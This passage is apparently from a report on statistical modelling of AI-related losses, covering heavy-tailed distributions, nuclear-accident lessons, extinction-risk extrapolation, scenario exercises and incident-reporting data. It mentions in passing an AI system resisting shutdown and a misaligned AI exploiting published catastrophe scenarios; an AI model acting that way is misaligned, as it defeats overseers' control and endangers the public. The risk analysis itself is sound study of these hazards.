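Analysts can also borrow a curve from a better-documented process. Perrier (2025) calls such a curve a "lookalike distribution" in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* and describes two ways to use one. In the first, the analyst starts with the curve for a comparable process without AI, such as picking goods with conventional robots, and adds a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavier tail. In the second, the analyst initially uses the borrowed curve unchanged, refits it as AI data arrive, and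 switches to another family of distributions if a goodness-of-fit test rejects it.

Perrier illustrates this with a simulated delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. When AI took over all three stages, the average total cost or delay fell from 13.0 to 11.8, and the chance of a total above 30 fell from 17% to 5%. But the average of the worst 5% of outcomes rose from 50 to 63. In a second simulation, which modelled failures as moves between working and broken states, AI raised the average from 40 to 44 and the average of the worst 5% from 130 to 211.

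Perrier built the heavier tails into the simulations, so these results do not show that AI makes tails heavier. One of the heavy-tailed distributions also has little effect in practice because its scale is too small. The lognormal meant to represent extreme forecasting errors exceeds 18 less than 1% of the time, while about 7% of the AI system's ordinary errors are at least that large.

For a borrowed tail to be right, the balance between how fast damage grows and how fast people stop it has to match. In the earlier model of compounding harm, the tail index is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate. Suppose the borrowed index is 1.4, but damage from AI agents grows twice as fast and people stop it no sooner. The index falls to 0.7, and the loss that 1 in 1,000 incidents exceeds rises from about 140 times the threshold to about 19,000 times. The typical size of a loss can differ. If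 AI losses are ten times as large as the borrowed ones at every percentile, the analyst can multiply by ten and keep the tail index.

The most a victim can lose should also be similar, which is why the French police complaints were a poor guide to company losses. The tail index can also change depending on what counts as one incident and which incidents get recorded, as it did for fraud campaigns and news-based databases.

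Refitting corrects errors in ordinary losses much faster than errors in the tail. Suppose AI incidents follow the borrowed curve except for a 2% share of extreme failures, the share Perrier uses for forecasting. There is a 36% chance that the first 50 incidents would include no extreme failure. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Perrier suggests, would also be slow to detect these failures, because 2% of incidents can shift the survival function by at most 0.02. By the standard table, it takes about 4,600 incidents for a gap that small to be significant at the 5% level. The Anderson–Darling test, which Perrier also suggests, gives the tail more weight and should do better, but it still needs some extreme failures in the data.

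### Damage beyond a critical threshold

A theory of how AI disasters happen could justify a heavy tail without borrowed data. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers an AI system whose behaviour depends on a randomly varying control parameter, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks. The system returns to a safe state after small disturbances until the parameter passes a critical value. The safe state then disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one, as a ball rolls away when its hollow flattens out. Perrier argues that the chance of extreme damage is then essentially the chance of crossing the critical value, and that the damage can follow a power law.

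Whether a crossing produces a heavy tail depends on how damage varies with s, the distance by which the parameter exceeds the critical value. We worked out three cases.

| Damage beyond the critical value | Distribution of s | Tail of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as s^(−q) | any, if values just above zero are possible | power law with index 1/q |
| Grows as s^q | power law with index k | power law with index k/q |
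| Grows as s^q | exponential | every average is finite |

The crossing itself creates the heavy tail only in the first case. Damage exceeds y when s is smaller than y^(−1/q), and the probability that s lands in such a short interval is roughly proportional to the interval's length. If q is 1, this is the earlier example of the reciprocal of a random number. But in the first case, damage must be greatest just past the critical value and decrease further beyond it. This is hard to imagine if the parameter is computing power, because a model barely past the danger point would have to do more harm than one far past it.

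In the second case, the heavy tail was already present in the parameter, and the jump only changes its index. Perrier's theorem assumes that the system's harmful state grows without limit as the parameter approaches the critical value from above. In the worked example, however, the harmful state grows with the square root of s. If damage is proportional to the square of that state, it is proportional to s and has the same tail index as the parameter. Perrier accepts that the result depends on the parameter's distribution and that it is still unclear what the parameter would represent in a real AI system. The theory is therefore a reason to take heavy tails seriously, but it can't supply a tail index.

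### The warning from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of data and built their estimates from scenarios. In probabilistic safety assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through a tree of possible failures, and multiply the probabilities along each branch. Sornette and colleagues report that this method gave a core damage frequency of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so even the higher frequency implied only about one core damage accident, but there had been three to five, depending on how one counts the Fukushima reactors.

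That gap alone is weak evidence, because with 1 to 1.5 expected cases, the chance of three or more is 8% to 19%. Large releases of radioactivity are harder to attribute to chance. The assessments implied at most 0.1 to 0.15 of them, but two to four had occurred. If the assessments were right, the chance of two or more was about 1% or less.

Recorded losses gave the tail index near 0.7 mentioned earlier. The safety assessments implied a risk that Sornette and colleagues call "bounded", meaning that it has a finite mean and variance, not a maximum loss. They fitted their cascade model to both curves to find the source of the difference. For the safety assessments, an accident had a 90% chance of continuing at each stage, and each stage multiplied the additional damage by 1.05. For the recorded losses, the figures were 95% and 1.10.

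We calculate that these small differences reduce the tail index from 2.2 to 0.54. In the far tail, a loss 100 times as large is about 21,000 times rarer under the safety assessments, but only 12 times rarer under the recorded losses. An AI risk model that multiplies probabilities through a long chain of failures could be equally sensitive to small errors in those probabilities, which nobody knows to within 5%.

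Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, repeated the analysis with 174 events and found an even heavier tail. For the 59 losses above $20 million after 1980, the tail index was about 0.55, and we calculate a standard error of roughly 0.07. The 44 losses before 1980 had a higher median ($283 million, compared with $77 million after 1980), but their tail fell off exponentially. The earlier study had found no significant change over time.

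An analyst in 1980 could therefore have chosen an exponential distribution because it fitted the data. With that median, the distribution would have given an average loss of about $400 million, and a loss the size of Fukushima's, roughly $166 billion, would have seemed impossible. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They also think companies began reporting more small events, which would lower the median without any change in safety.

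Safety specialists have replied that the method is sound but that most assessments cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. Recorded losses also include the effects of earthquakes, floods and other outside events, so the two curves measure different things. This is a fair defence of the engineers, many of whom never meant their figures to represent total risk, but anyone who uses the figures that way still leaves out the risk from outside events. A model of AI risk that covers only the failures its designers thought of would have the same gap.

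Critics also reply that nuclear risk has no stable statistics, because every reactor is different and the industry changes its designs after each accident. For example, the 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain led to the principle of several barriers against radioactive releases, and Three Mile Island led to control-room simulators for individual plants. Wheatley and colleagues respond that insurers successfully price other risks that change as people learn. They found almost no difference between losses in the 1980s and those after 1990 (p = 0.98), although a test on 59 events would miss a moderate change. They also found a break around 1980, which partly supports the critics. AI systems change much faster than reactors, so the critics' objection is stronger for AI.

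Sornette and colleagues warn that their database, compiled largely from press reports and archives, is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. Selective reporting may also have made the tail look heavier than it is, but the selection would have to be very strong to produce an estimated index of 0.55 if the true index were above 1.

The expected loss again depends on the assumed maximum. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a mean loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the maximum is ten times that. We get about $4 billion for the higher maximum from their published formula, which is still nearly three times their estimate for the lower one.

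They also looked for "dragon kings", extreme events that don't belong to the same distribution as smaller ones. The four largest radioactive releases cluster well above what a power law fitted to smaller releases would predict (p = 0.04). This resembles Perrier's idea of a critical value, since accidents that pass a certain point seem to run out of control. However, the test used only 15 releases, and the evidence from dollar losses was weaker, with p-values of about 0.1.

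### From smaller disasters to extinction

Some people estimate the risk of human extinction by extending a curve fitted to smaller disasters. Vasco Grilo, who has fitted many curves to deaths from wars and terrorism, has used this approach to question high estimates of extinction risk from AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. Someone believes that there is a 6% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years, for instance from a 20% chance of superintelligent AI by then and a 30% chance that it kills everyone.
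2. The death tolls of AI catastrophes follow a power law with a tail index of 1.60, the average of the indices fitted to battle deaths per war.
3. With this index, a toll ten times as large has a probability of 10^(−1.60), or 2.5%, relative to the smaller one.
4. Extinction is ten times as large as the loss of 10% of the population, so the chance of losing at least 10% must be 6% divided by 2.5%, or 239%.

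Together, the 6% estimate and the power law imply a probability above 100%, so they can't both be right. The arithmetic is correct, but we can't tell from it which one to reject, and the contradiction depends on the tail index. We repeated the calculation with the nuclear estimates.

| Tail index | Source of the index | Implied chance of losing at least 10% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | battle deaths per war | 239% |
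| 0.70 | nuclear losses, first study | 30% |
| 0.55 | nuclear losses after 1980 | 21% |

The contradiction disappears if the index is below about 1.22. Nuclear losses in dollars are a poor guide to deaths from AI, but battle deaths aren't obviously better. Wars grow through decisions by governments and armies, which can also negotiate or surrender. A pathogen designed with AI, or an AI system that resists shutdown, would spread and stop in other ways. The same problem arises with any distribution borrowed because it looks similar.

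A more fundamental objection is that extinction may have its own mechanism. If a superintelligent AI would either kill everyone or kill nobody, the chance of losing at least 10% of the population would be only slightly above 6%, and no power law fitted to smaller disasters would apply. The nuclear dragon kings show that a separate regime for extreme events is possible, but they are not evidence for this one. Anyone who makes this objection must also accept that records of AI incidents can neither support nor refute the 6% estimate, because extinction would have nothing to do with smaller disasters.

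Even people who mostly trust the power law have to allow for being wrong. Suppose someone gives 99% weight to a model in which the risk is 0.004% and 1% weight to one in which it is 6%. The weighted average is 0.064%, and 94% of it comes from the less trusted model, so a single poorly founded estimate can dominate the result. Using the median model avoids this and gives 0.004%, but it ignores the possibility that the minority view is right. Decisions about how much to spend on prevention should use the average, so effort should go into checking whether the 6% model deserves even 1% weight.

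A power law could also overstate the risk. It implies that a toll that has reached 8 billion deaths is as likely to double as one that has reached 4 billion, although only about 8 billion people exist. Grilo expects the tail to thin out as tolls approach the whole population. An analyst who instead counts every impossible toll as extinction adds the probability of all those tolls to the probability of extinction.

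*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) tests how much the choice of curve matters. Grilo took estimates of the share of the world's population that died in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000, and fitted 111 types of curve to the worst 10% of years. The table shows two of those curves and a pure power law that we added for comparison.

| Curve | Annual chance of losing at least 1% | At least 10% | Everyone |
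|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, as fitted | 0.64% | about 1 in 10^16 | 0 |
| Generalised Pareto, as fitted | 1.84% | 0.25% | 0.035% |
| Pure power law (our calculation) | 0.64% | 0.010% | 0.00017% |

The probabilities on the curve labelled Pareto almost exactly match an exponential that starts at the 90th percentile, a toll of 0.215% of the population, so the curve is not a power law in the usual sense. The software probably shifted it sideways, which can make a Pareto nearly exponential. The published results therefore compare a thin tail with a very heavy one, whose tail index is about 0.85. Our pure power law, which matches the curve labelled Pareto at 0.215% and 1%, has an index of about 1.8.

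The generalised Pareto's extinction risk of 0.035% a year is not credible either. The curve implies that the toll should have exceeded 1% in about 11 years between 1400 and 2000, but the worst year on record reached 0.99%. Years within the same war aren't independent, which weakens this check, but Grilo also considers the curve a much worse fit than the Pareto. Across all 111 types of curve, the median extinction risk was zero and the mean was 0.59% a year. The mean is hard to reconcile with history, since at that rate humanity would have had about a 3% chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

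Because the results varied so much, Grilo put more weight on ordinary power laws fitted to progressively smaller groups of the worst years. He estimated an extinction risk of about 0.012% a year using roughly the worst half of all years, 0.001% using only years with tolls above about 0.1%, and about 1 in 100 billion using the worst 32 years. He prefers estimates from the far tail and concludes that the risk is astronomically low before one considers specific evidence about modern weapons.

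Looking at the far tail is reasonable, but the 32 years in the sample are not separate events. The highest tolls occurred during the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), so one war could account for most of the sample. The ranking also depends on a correction for missing records, without which the worst years fall in the two world wars. Peter Brecke, who compiled the underlying catalogue, guessed that it includes only 3% to 5% of conflict deaths around 1400, and called his figures little better than a wild guess.

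The conflict data are good evidence that wars like those of the past six centuries were unlikely to kill everyone. But they can't support a figure as small as 1 in 100 billion, because there is a far greater chance that the curve, the correction or the comparison with future wars is wrong. Applying the figure to AI would also assume that AI catastrophes grow and stop as wars do.

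## When to report a range of scenarios

Anyone who reports a single figure for expected harm has assumed a tail shape, even if the report never mentions it. This assumption hardly matters for some questions but can change the answer to others a hundredfold. In those cases, the analyst should report a range of scenarios, with several figures and the curve and maximum loss that produced each one.

### Signs that one figure will mislead

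Any of the five signs below is a reason to doubt a single expected-harm figure. The cut-offs are our own rules of thumb.

| Sign | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mean may be infinite | The 95% interval for the tail index includes 1 | 50 breaches with an index of 1.1, interval 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Rival curves fit about equally well | A likelihood comparison finds no significant winner | Cyber events with several victims, 2020–2024 |
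| The answer lies beyond the data | Fewer than about ten recorded losses exceed the size in question | A $200 billion cyber event |
| One event dominates | Removing the largest loss changes the mean severalfold | Anthropic's copyright settlement, 98% of the documented total |
| The process is changing | A curve fitted to the first half of the record fails to predict the second | Cyber catastrophes before and after 2004 |

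An interval entirely below 1 is also a warning, because the mean then depends on the assumed maximum. If the whole interval is above 1, the mean is finite, but the estimate of it may still be imprecise. For the largest losses in the French police complaints, the interval ran from about 1.3 to 1.9, so the average of the losses above the threshold could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.3 times the threshold.

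We suggest ten losses because a count of ten has a standard error of about three, or 30%. With fewer losses, the estimate depends increasingly on the curve. Extrapolation can still work if a good theory supports it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* criticizes extinction forecasts but makes an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the system is purely physical, so they can estimate how often larger ones occur. AI losses depend on technology and how people govern it, and no comparable theory exists for them.

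Collecting more incidents shrinks the largest event's share of total losses only if the mean loss is finite. The power law in the example with three matched curves has an infinite mean, so the total averages only about 3.3 times the largest loss, however many incidents the analyst collects.

The check for a changing process is the easiest to pass when it should fail. With ten losses above the threshold in each half of the record, a test would usually miss even a doubling of the tail index.

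### When one figure is enough

Estimating the median requires no assumption about the tail. With 100 independent losses, the 40th and 61st smallest form a 95% confidence interval for the median, whatever distribution the losses follow. If they followed the lognormal in the example, that interval would run from about $0.6 million to $1.6 million.

A count of losses above a threshold doesn't need a range of scenarios if the threshold lies well inside the data. If 10 of 100 losses exceed $10 million, the 95% interval for the true share is about 5% to 18%. A regulator can use that interval to estimate how many reports a $10 million threshold would produce, without assuming a tail shape.

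A low cap has a similar effect on the mean, so an insurer with a $10 million limit per incident can reasonably use a single estimate.

Selective reporting can still distort all of these figures, and no choice of tail corrects it.

### Averaging across curves

An analyst who can't choose between two curves could give each a weight and average the results. Suppose the power law, whose mean is infinite, gets 10% and the lognormal gets 90%. The weighted average of the two means is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the power law's weight were one in a million.

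Capping losses makes the mean finite. With these weights, the mean loss is $5.7 million with a $1 billion cap and $15 million with a $1 trillion cap.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so averaging works for them. The chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion is 0.004 under the power law and about 0.00006 under the lognormal, which gives

0.1 × 0.004 + 0.9 × 0.00006 ≈ 0.00045,

or about 4.5 in 10,000. The power law contributes 88% of this, despite its weight of only 10%. At two incidents a year, the return period is about 1,100 years, compared with 125 under the power law alone and 8,300 under the lognormal alone.

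Quantiles should also come from the averaged probabilities. Calculated this way, the loss that 1 in 1,000 incidents exceeds is about $450 million, not far above the lognormal's $258 million. But the loss that 1 in 10,000 exceeds is $7.3 billion, about nine times the lognormal's figure. The 90% weight on the lognormal matters less at more extreme quantiles.

The weights are hard to justify, and data without extreme losses change them slowly. If 100 incidents include no loss above $1 billion, that fact alone lowers the weight on the power law only from 10% to 7%. A single randomly drawn incident above $1 billion would raise it from 10% to 88%. It is therefore better to show the result for several weights. The return period of a $1 billion loss is about 5,000 years with a weight of 1% on the power law and about 250 years with a weight of 50%.

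### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply similar reasoning to any calculation of a very small risk. They point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, the full probability is

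P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported risk.

The exponential in our example gives a loss above $1 billion a probability of 10^−100. If there is even a one in a million chance that the power law is right instead, the overall probability is at least 4 in a billion. A figure like 10^−100 therefore reflects the choice of curve and is almost useless as an estimate of the risk.

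Ord and colleagues give reasons to think that flaws are common enough to matter. In one statistical model, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers under close scrutiny. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative.

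The researchers divide possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. For a tail estimate, the theory is the account of how harm spreads and stops, and the model is the choice of curve and threshold. Calculation errors also occur in tail estimates. The 906-year return period in the cyber catastrophe study may be one, because it is inconsistent with the study's other figures.

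Doubt about an argument can also lower a risk estimate, but not by much if the estimate is already close to zero. For a moderate risk, such as 10%, a small chance of error makes little difference. The researchers admit that P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument is wrong, is very difficult to estimate. A rival curve gives a value for it, but only for the one error the analyst has thought of. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps more, because both would have to fail.

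### Scenarios in place of a curve

The US government already uses scenarios for terrorism, a risk with too few losses to fit a tail. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, it shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but that there have been too few terrorist attacks to do so. Since 2017, Treasury has therefore asked insurers what a specific hypothetical attack would cost them. The scenario changes every year, and larger insurers have to respond, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

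The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in detail. At 11:00 a.m. on June 10, 2025, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane 70 metres above a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Property damage is 100% within 100 metres, 50% out to 300 metres and 25% out to 500 metres. Malware disables a large cloud provider at the same moment, and each insurer must assume it is the provider whose failure would cost that insurer most. A quarter of the provider's services return after 18 hours, and the last quarter after seven days.

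By our sums, insurers estimated that they would lose $14.6 billion in the Ashburn attack, including $12.9 billion under cyber policies. Their estimate for the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, was $1.5 billion. Treasury does not ask how likely either attack is, so nobody can calculate an expected loss from the answers, but they do show who would pay. The government would pay about $0.3 billion for Newark and $4.8 billion for Ashburn, and only the Ashburn attack would lead to payments to every category of insurer that answered.

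The U.S. Treasury also ran a cyber model that does include probabilities. One exercise modeled losses from a ransomware worm attacking a common operating system, on policies written by 61 insurers. The average annual loss is $239 million. The 1-in-50-year loss is zero, the 1-in-100-year loss is $3.3 billion, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss is $49 billion, about 200 times the average. We calculate that the worst ten or so of the 10,000 simulations account for at least a fifth of the average, so the average alone would be a poor summary even if the model were right.

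Scenarios from different studies are often hard to compare. Henderson and colleagues note that earlier studies of extreme cyber events used different methods and estimated losses from 0.2% to 2% of GDP. Eling, Elvedi and Falco (2023), in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios*, applied one method to six widely discussed scenarios and estimated losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion. Their model starts with the share of a sector's output that an attack stops, then tracks how the shortfall spreads to dependent sectors and how quickly each sector recovers.

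A later summary by Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, gives a wider range and does not explain the difference:

| Scenario | Estimated US loss |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider failure | $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion |
| Telecommunications failure | $1.5 billion |
| Attack on hospitals | $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6 billion to $34.8 billion |
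| Loss of municipal services | $23.3 billion |
| Failure across several critical sectors | $24.2 billion to $47.1 billion |

The hospital estimate varies tenfold, mainly because of uncertainty about how quickly hospitals would recover. Reporting a single expected loss would hide how much depends on recovery time, which hospitals can work on.

Eling concludes that such losses are broadly insurable, since the largest is about 0.3% of US GDP. However, the largest of six chosen scenarios is not an upper limit. Johansmeyer's list of past catastrophes includes two losses of around $73 billion, although those early figures are doubtful. Estimates also depend heavily on the details of the scenario. In Treasury's Ashburn attack scenario, which also centres on a cloud failure, insurers' cyber losses are ten times the top of Eling's range for the whole economy. The two figures don't contradict each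 other, because Treasury's attack is far more severe, but "a cloud outage" alone is too vague a description to estimate losses from.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

Carpenter and colleagues take the terrorism data call as a model for AI and add the probabilities it leaves out. Their process, which they call dark speculation, runs in rounds:

1. An agency, such as a government body, non-profit or insurer, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers.
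2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the probability of the event over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines the imagined and observed risks, publishes the account and the new total, and writes another scenario.

In their model, an analyst who skips this process notices only a share π of the imagined risks and so underestimates the expected annual loss by (1 − π) × frequency × mean severity. If an unrecorded type of catastrophe would cost $50 billion once a century and π is 0.3, the analyst misses $350 million of the $500 million expected each year.

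The writers and underwriters work separately so that a vivid story doesn't inflate the estimate of its probability. This helps only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If they are as anxious as the writers, one exaggerated estimate could push the total past the point where a regulator would halt or delay AI. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to dilute the estimate.

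The researchers assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, adding noise but no bias. That is optimistic, since the researchers also accept that scenario writers may favour dramatic or familiar events. An exact sequence of events on a named subway line will almost certainly never happen, so the underwriters have to price it as an example of a wider class. The agency then has to make sure that the classes don't overlap, or it will count some risks twice. Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because a misaligned AI system might choose actions that nobody had described. The researchers suggest keeping some scenarios private, but outsiders could not then check them.

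The process still produces an expected loss, which has all the problems of a mean, including that it may not exist. We think the agency should instead ask underwriters for several percentiles of the loss and the largest loss they consider possible.

### Objections to ranges

A manager can often make a budget decision with a range as wide as $10 million to $211 million. If a safeguard would cut the number of incidents from two a year to one, it would save the mean loss of one incident each year, which is $5 million under the lognormal, $12 million under the power law with a $1 billion cap, and $105 million under the power law with a $1 trillion cap. A safeguard that costs $4 million a year is therefore worth buying under all three assumptions.

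If it costs $8 million, the answer depends on the curve, and the manager can calculate how much weight on the power law would justify buying it. The weight needed is about 3% if losses are capped at $1 trillion and about 40% if they are capped at $1 billion. A company that can lose at most $1 billion could reasonably decline, while a government that cares about everyone's losses should probably pay, and a single figure would not show why they disagree.

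Some decisions need a single number. An insurer, for example, has to quote a price. It can pick one from the range, but it should record the price as a decision and name the curve and cap it assumed.

The more serious objection is that a range only moves the guesswork into the choice of endpoints and weights. AI as Normal Technology makes a strong case against probabilities that have no sound basis. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%. Track records can't settle who is right, because a forecaster who is otherwise perfect but never gives a probability below 1% would need to make on the order of 100 million forecasts before a standard scoring rule reliably exposed the error.

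The same criticism applies to our 10% weight, which we chose for illustration. But an analyst who reports only the lognormal mean has given the power law a weight of zero, which is also a judgement, and usually a worse one. A range at least lets readers substitute their own weight or cap. It can still mislead if the analyst adds extreme scenarios until the range is wide enough to support any conclusion, so the analyst should explain why each curve is included and drop any that are inconsistent with the data.

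The essay recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible for cheap measures. But as a general rule, it would exclude the $8 million safeguard no matter how likely the power law was, because the safeguard loses money under the milder curve.

### A sample report

The following example uses the matched lognormal and power law. The company and its data are invented.

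*Expected losses from AI agent failures*

The company expects two incidents a year. Severity data come from 100 incidents at similar companies, with a median loss of $1 million and ten losses above $10 million. The largest loss, $250 million, makes up 30% of total losses.

We give a range for the mean and for rare losses because the ten largest losses are consistent with a tail index between 0.3 and 1.1, and a likelihood comparison does not distinguish the lognormal from the power law. We rejected the exponential because, when matched to the 90th percentile, it predicts 21 losses below $1 million, but there were 50.

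| | Lognormal | Power law, $1 billion cap | Power law, $1 trillion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Average insured loss, $10 million limit | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $25 million | $211 million |
| Loss that 1 in 1,000 incidents reaches | $258 million | $1 billion (the cap) | $7.3 billion |
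| Return period of a loss of at least $1 billion | 8,300 years | 125 years | 125 years |

The $1 billion cap is the company's net worth, the most its owners can lose. The $1 trillion cap is an assumption rather than an estimate, and it allows for harm to customers and the public.

The table leaves out sampling error. If the power law holds above $10 million, the return period for a $1 billion loss ranges from about 17 to 920 years across the interval for the tail index. All the figures assume that next year's incidents will resemble the recorded ones, and that the companies in the data were as likely to report small losses as large ones.

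## What data would narrow the uncertainty

Based on the ten largest losses in the sample report, the tail index could be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.1. More losses of that size would narrow the interval. The number needed depends on how close the true index is to 1, where the mean becomes infinite.

### How many large losses it takes

With the same standard error as for data breaches, α/√k for k incidents above the threshold, a 95% interval centred on α excludes 1 once k exceeds

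(1.96 × α / (α − 1))².

By our calculation, it takes about 465 incidents to tell an index of 1.1 from 1.0, but only about 35 to tell 1.5 from 1.0. Even with that many incidents, the chance of telling them apart is only about 50%, because the estimate can easily fall closer to 1 than the true index does. The last column shows how many incidents would raise that chance to about 80%.

| True tail index | Incidents for the interval to just exclude 1 | Incidents for an 80% chance of excluding 1 |
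|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 465 | 910 |
| 1.2 | 139 | 260 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 60 |

Only incidents above the threshold count towards these totals. If one incident in ten exceeds it, an analyst needs 4,650 incidents to get 465 that count. That is about half of the 9,001 incidents Allmendinger and colleagues found in three AI databases, but most of those incidents have no loss figure.

The largest incidents also provide the most evidence about which curve is right. In the example with matched curves, one more loss above $10 million would not help distinguish the lognormal from the power law, but one above $1 billion would be strong evidence for the power law.

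Complete records of incidents above a fixed severity threshold would narrow the uncertainty more than partial records of all incidents. If an incident ten times as large is 26% more likely to enter a database, a true tail index of 1.1 is estimated as about 1.0, and collecting more incidents in the same way does not correct the error.

The threshold must also be low enough for losses above it to accumulate quickly. Suppose 200 incidents a year follow the example's power law, with its index of 0.70. An analyst needs about 50 losses above the threshold for a good chance of showing that the index is below 1. Collecting that many takes two and a half years with a threshold of $10 million and about 60 years with one of $1 billion.

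### Six fields and the errors they prevent

| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Loss in money or people, with lower and upper bounds | Leaving out uncertain losses or treating guesses as exact |
| Reporting threshold in the same units | Mistaking selective reporting for a heavy tail |
| Dated updates | Treating an early estimate as the final loss |
| Policy limit and deductible | Treating an insurer's payout as the whole loss |
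| Shared event identifier | Counting one event many times, or many linked losses as independent |
| Amount of use | Mistaking wider use for greater danger |

A policy limit is easy to record and can make a large difference to the estimated tail index. In the earlier list of ten invented losses, the five above $50,000 gave an index of 0.51. If an insurer had paid at most $1 million, its records would show the $9 million loss as $1 million, and treating that figure as exact would raise the index to 0.66. An analyst who knew the figure was only a lower bound would count just the four exactly known losses in the formula's numerator but still include all five in the denominator. The index would then be 0.53, close to the original estimate.

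Deductibles reduce small insurance payouts by a larger proportion than large ones. With a deductible of $50,000, an insurer pays $20,000 on a $70,000 loss and $8.95 million on a $9 million loss. The larger payout is 448 times the smaller one, compared with a ratio of 129 for the losses themselves, so a tail fitted to payouts can look too heavy.

Updates matter because information arrives late. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for vehicle incidents in the AIID. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that mean, then on 31 December the database will contain only about 59% of the year's incidents that it will eventually include, and a steady incident rate would look like a fall of about 40%. The size of a loss can take even longer to establish, as it did for the Yahoo breach.

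A shared event identifier also lets analysts estimate how many incidents are missing. Suppose two independent databases contain 40 and 30 losses above $10 million, and 24 appear in both. The first database has 24 of the second's 30, or 80%, so the true total is about 40/0.8, or 50. If the same comparison for losses of $1 million to $10 million shows that the first database has only 30% of them, analysts can estimate how much it over-represents larger losses and correct for that. If the databases draw on the same news articles, they are not independent, and the method would overstate how complete they are.

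Incident reporting can achieve high coverage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, cites an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems receive 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. If a database contained 91% of smaller losses and all losses ten times as large, the tail index estimated from it would be only about 0.04 too low.

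The amount of AI use affects the estimate of incident frequency rather than severity, but underwriters collect little data on how customers use AI, according to a Lloyd's Market Association survey cited by CSIS. Recording the amount at stake, such as the most money an agent can move, would also help, because losses can grow when companies trust agents with more.

### Serious-incident reports in the European Union

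The EU's AI Act has the broadest reporting duty of the schemes compared here, but it was not designed to measure losses. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. The article does not require them to state the size of the loss or set a deadline for a final figure.

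The threshold depends on the type of harm. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the Commission's draft guidance, under which damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the asset as intended, and should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. That is $500 for a $10,000 machine and $50 million for a $1 billion plant. A $1 million loss could therefore be reportable for one asset and not for another, and an analyst would have to find a dollar amount above which the reports are complete. Purely financial loss, such as money sent to a fraudster, is not a separate category.

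Reports about one event may also go to different places. For many high-risk systems, Article 73 covers only the effect on fundamental rights if another EU law already has an equivalent reporting duty. The draft reporting form has a field for parallel reports under other laws, which would help authorities avoid counting an incident twice. Linking reports from different companies affected by the same faulty model would require a further identifier.

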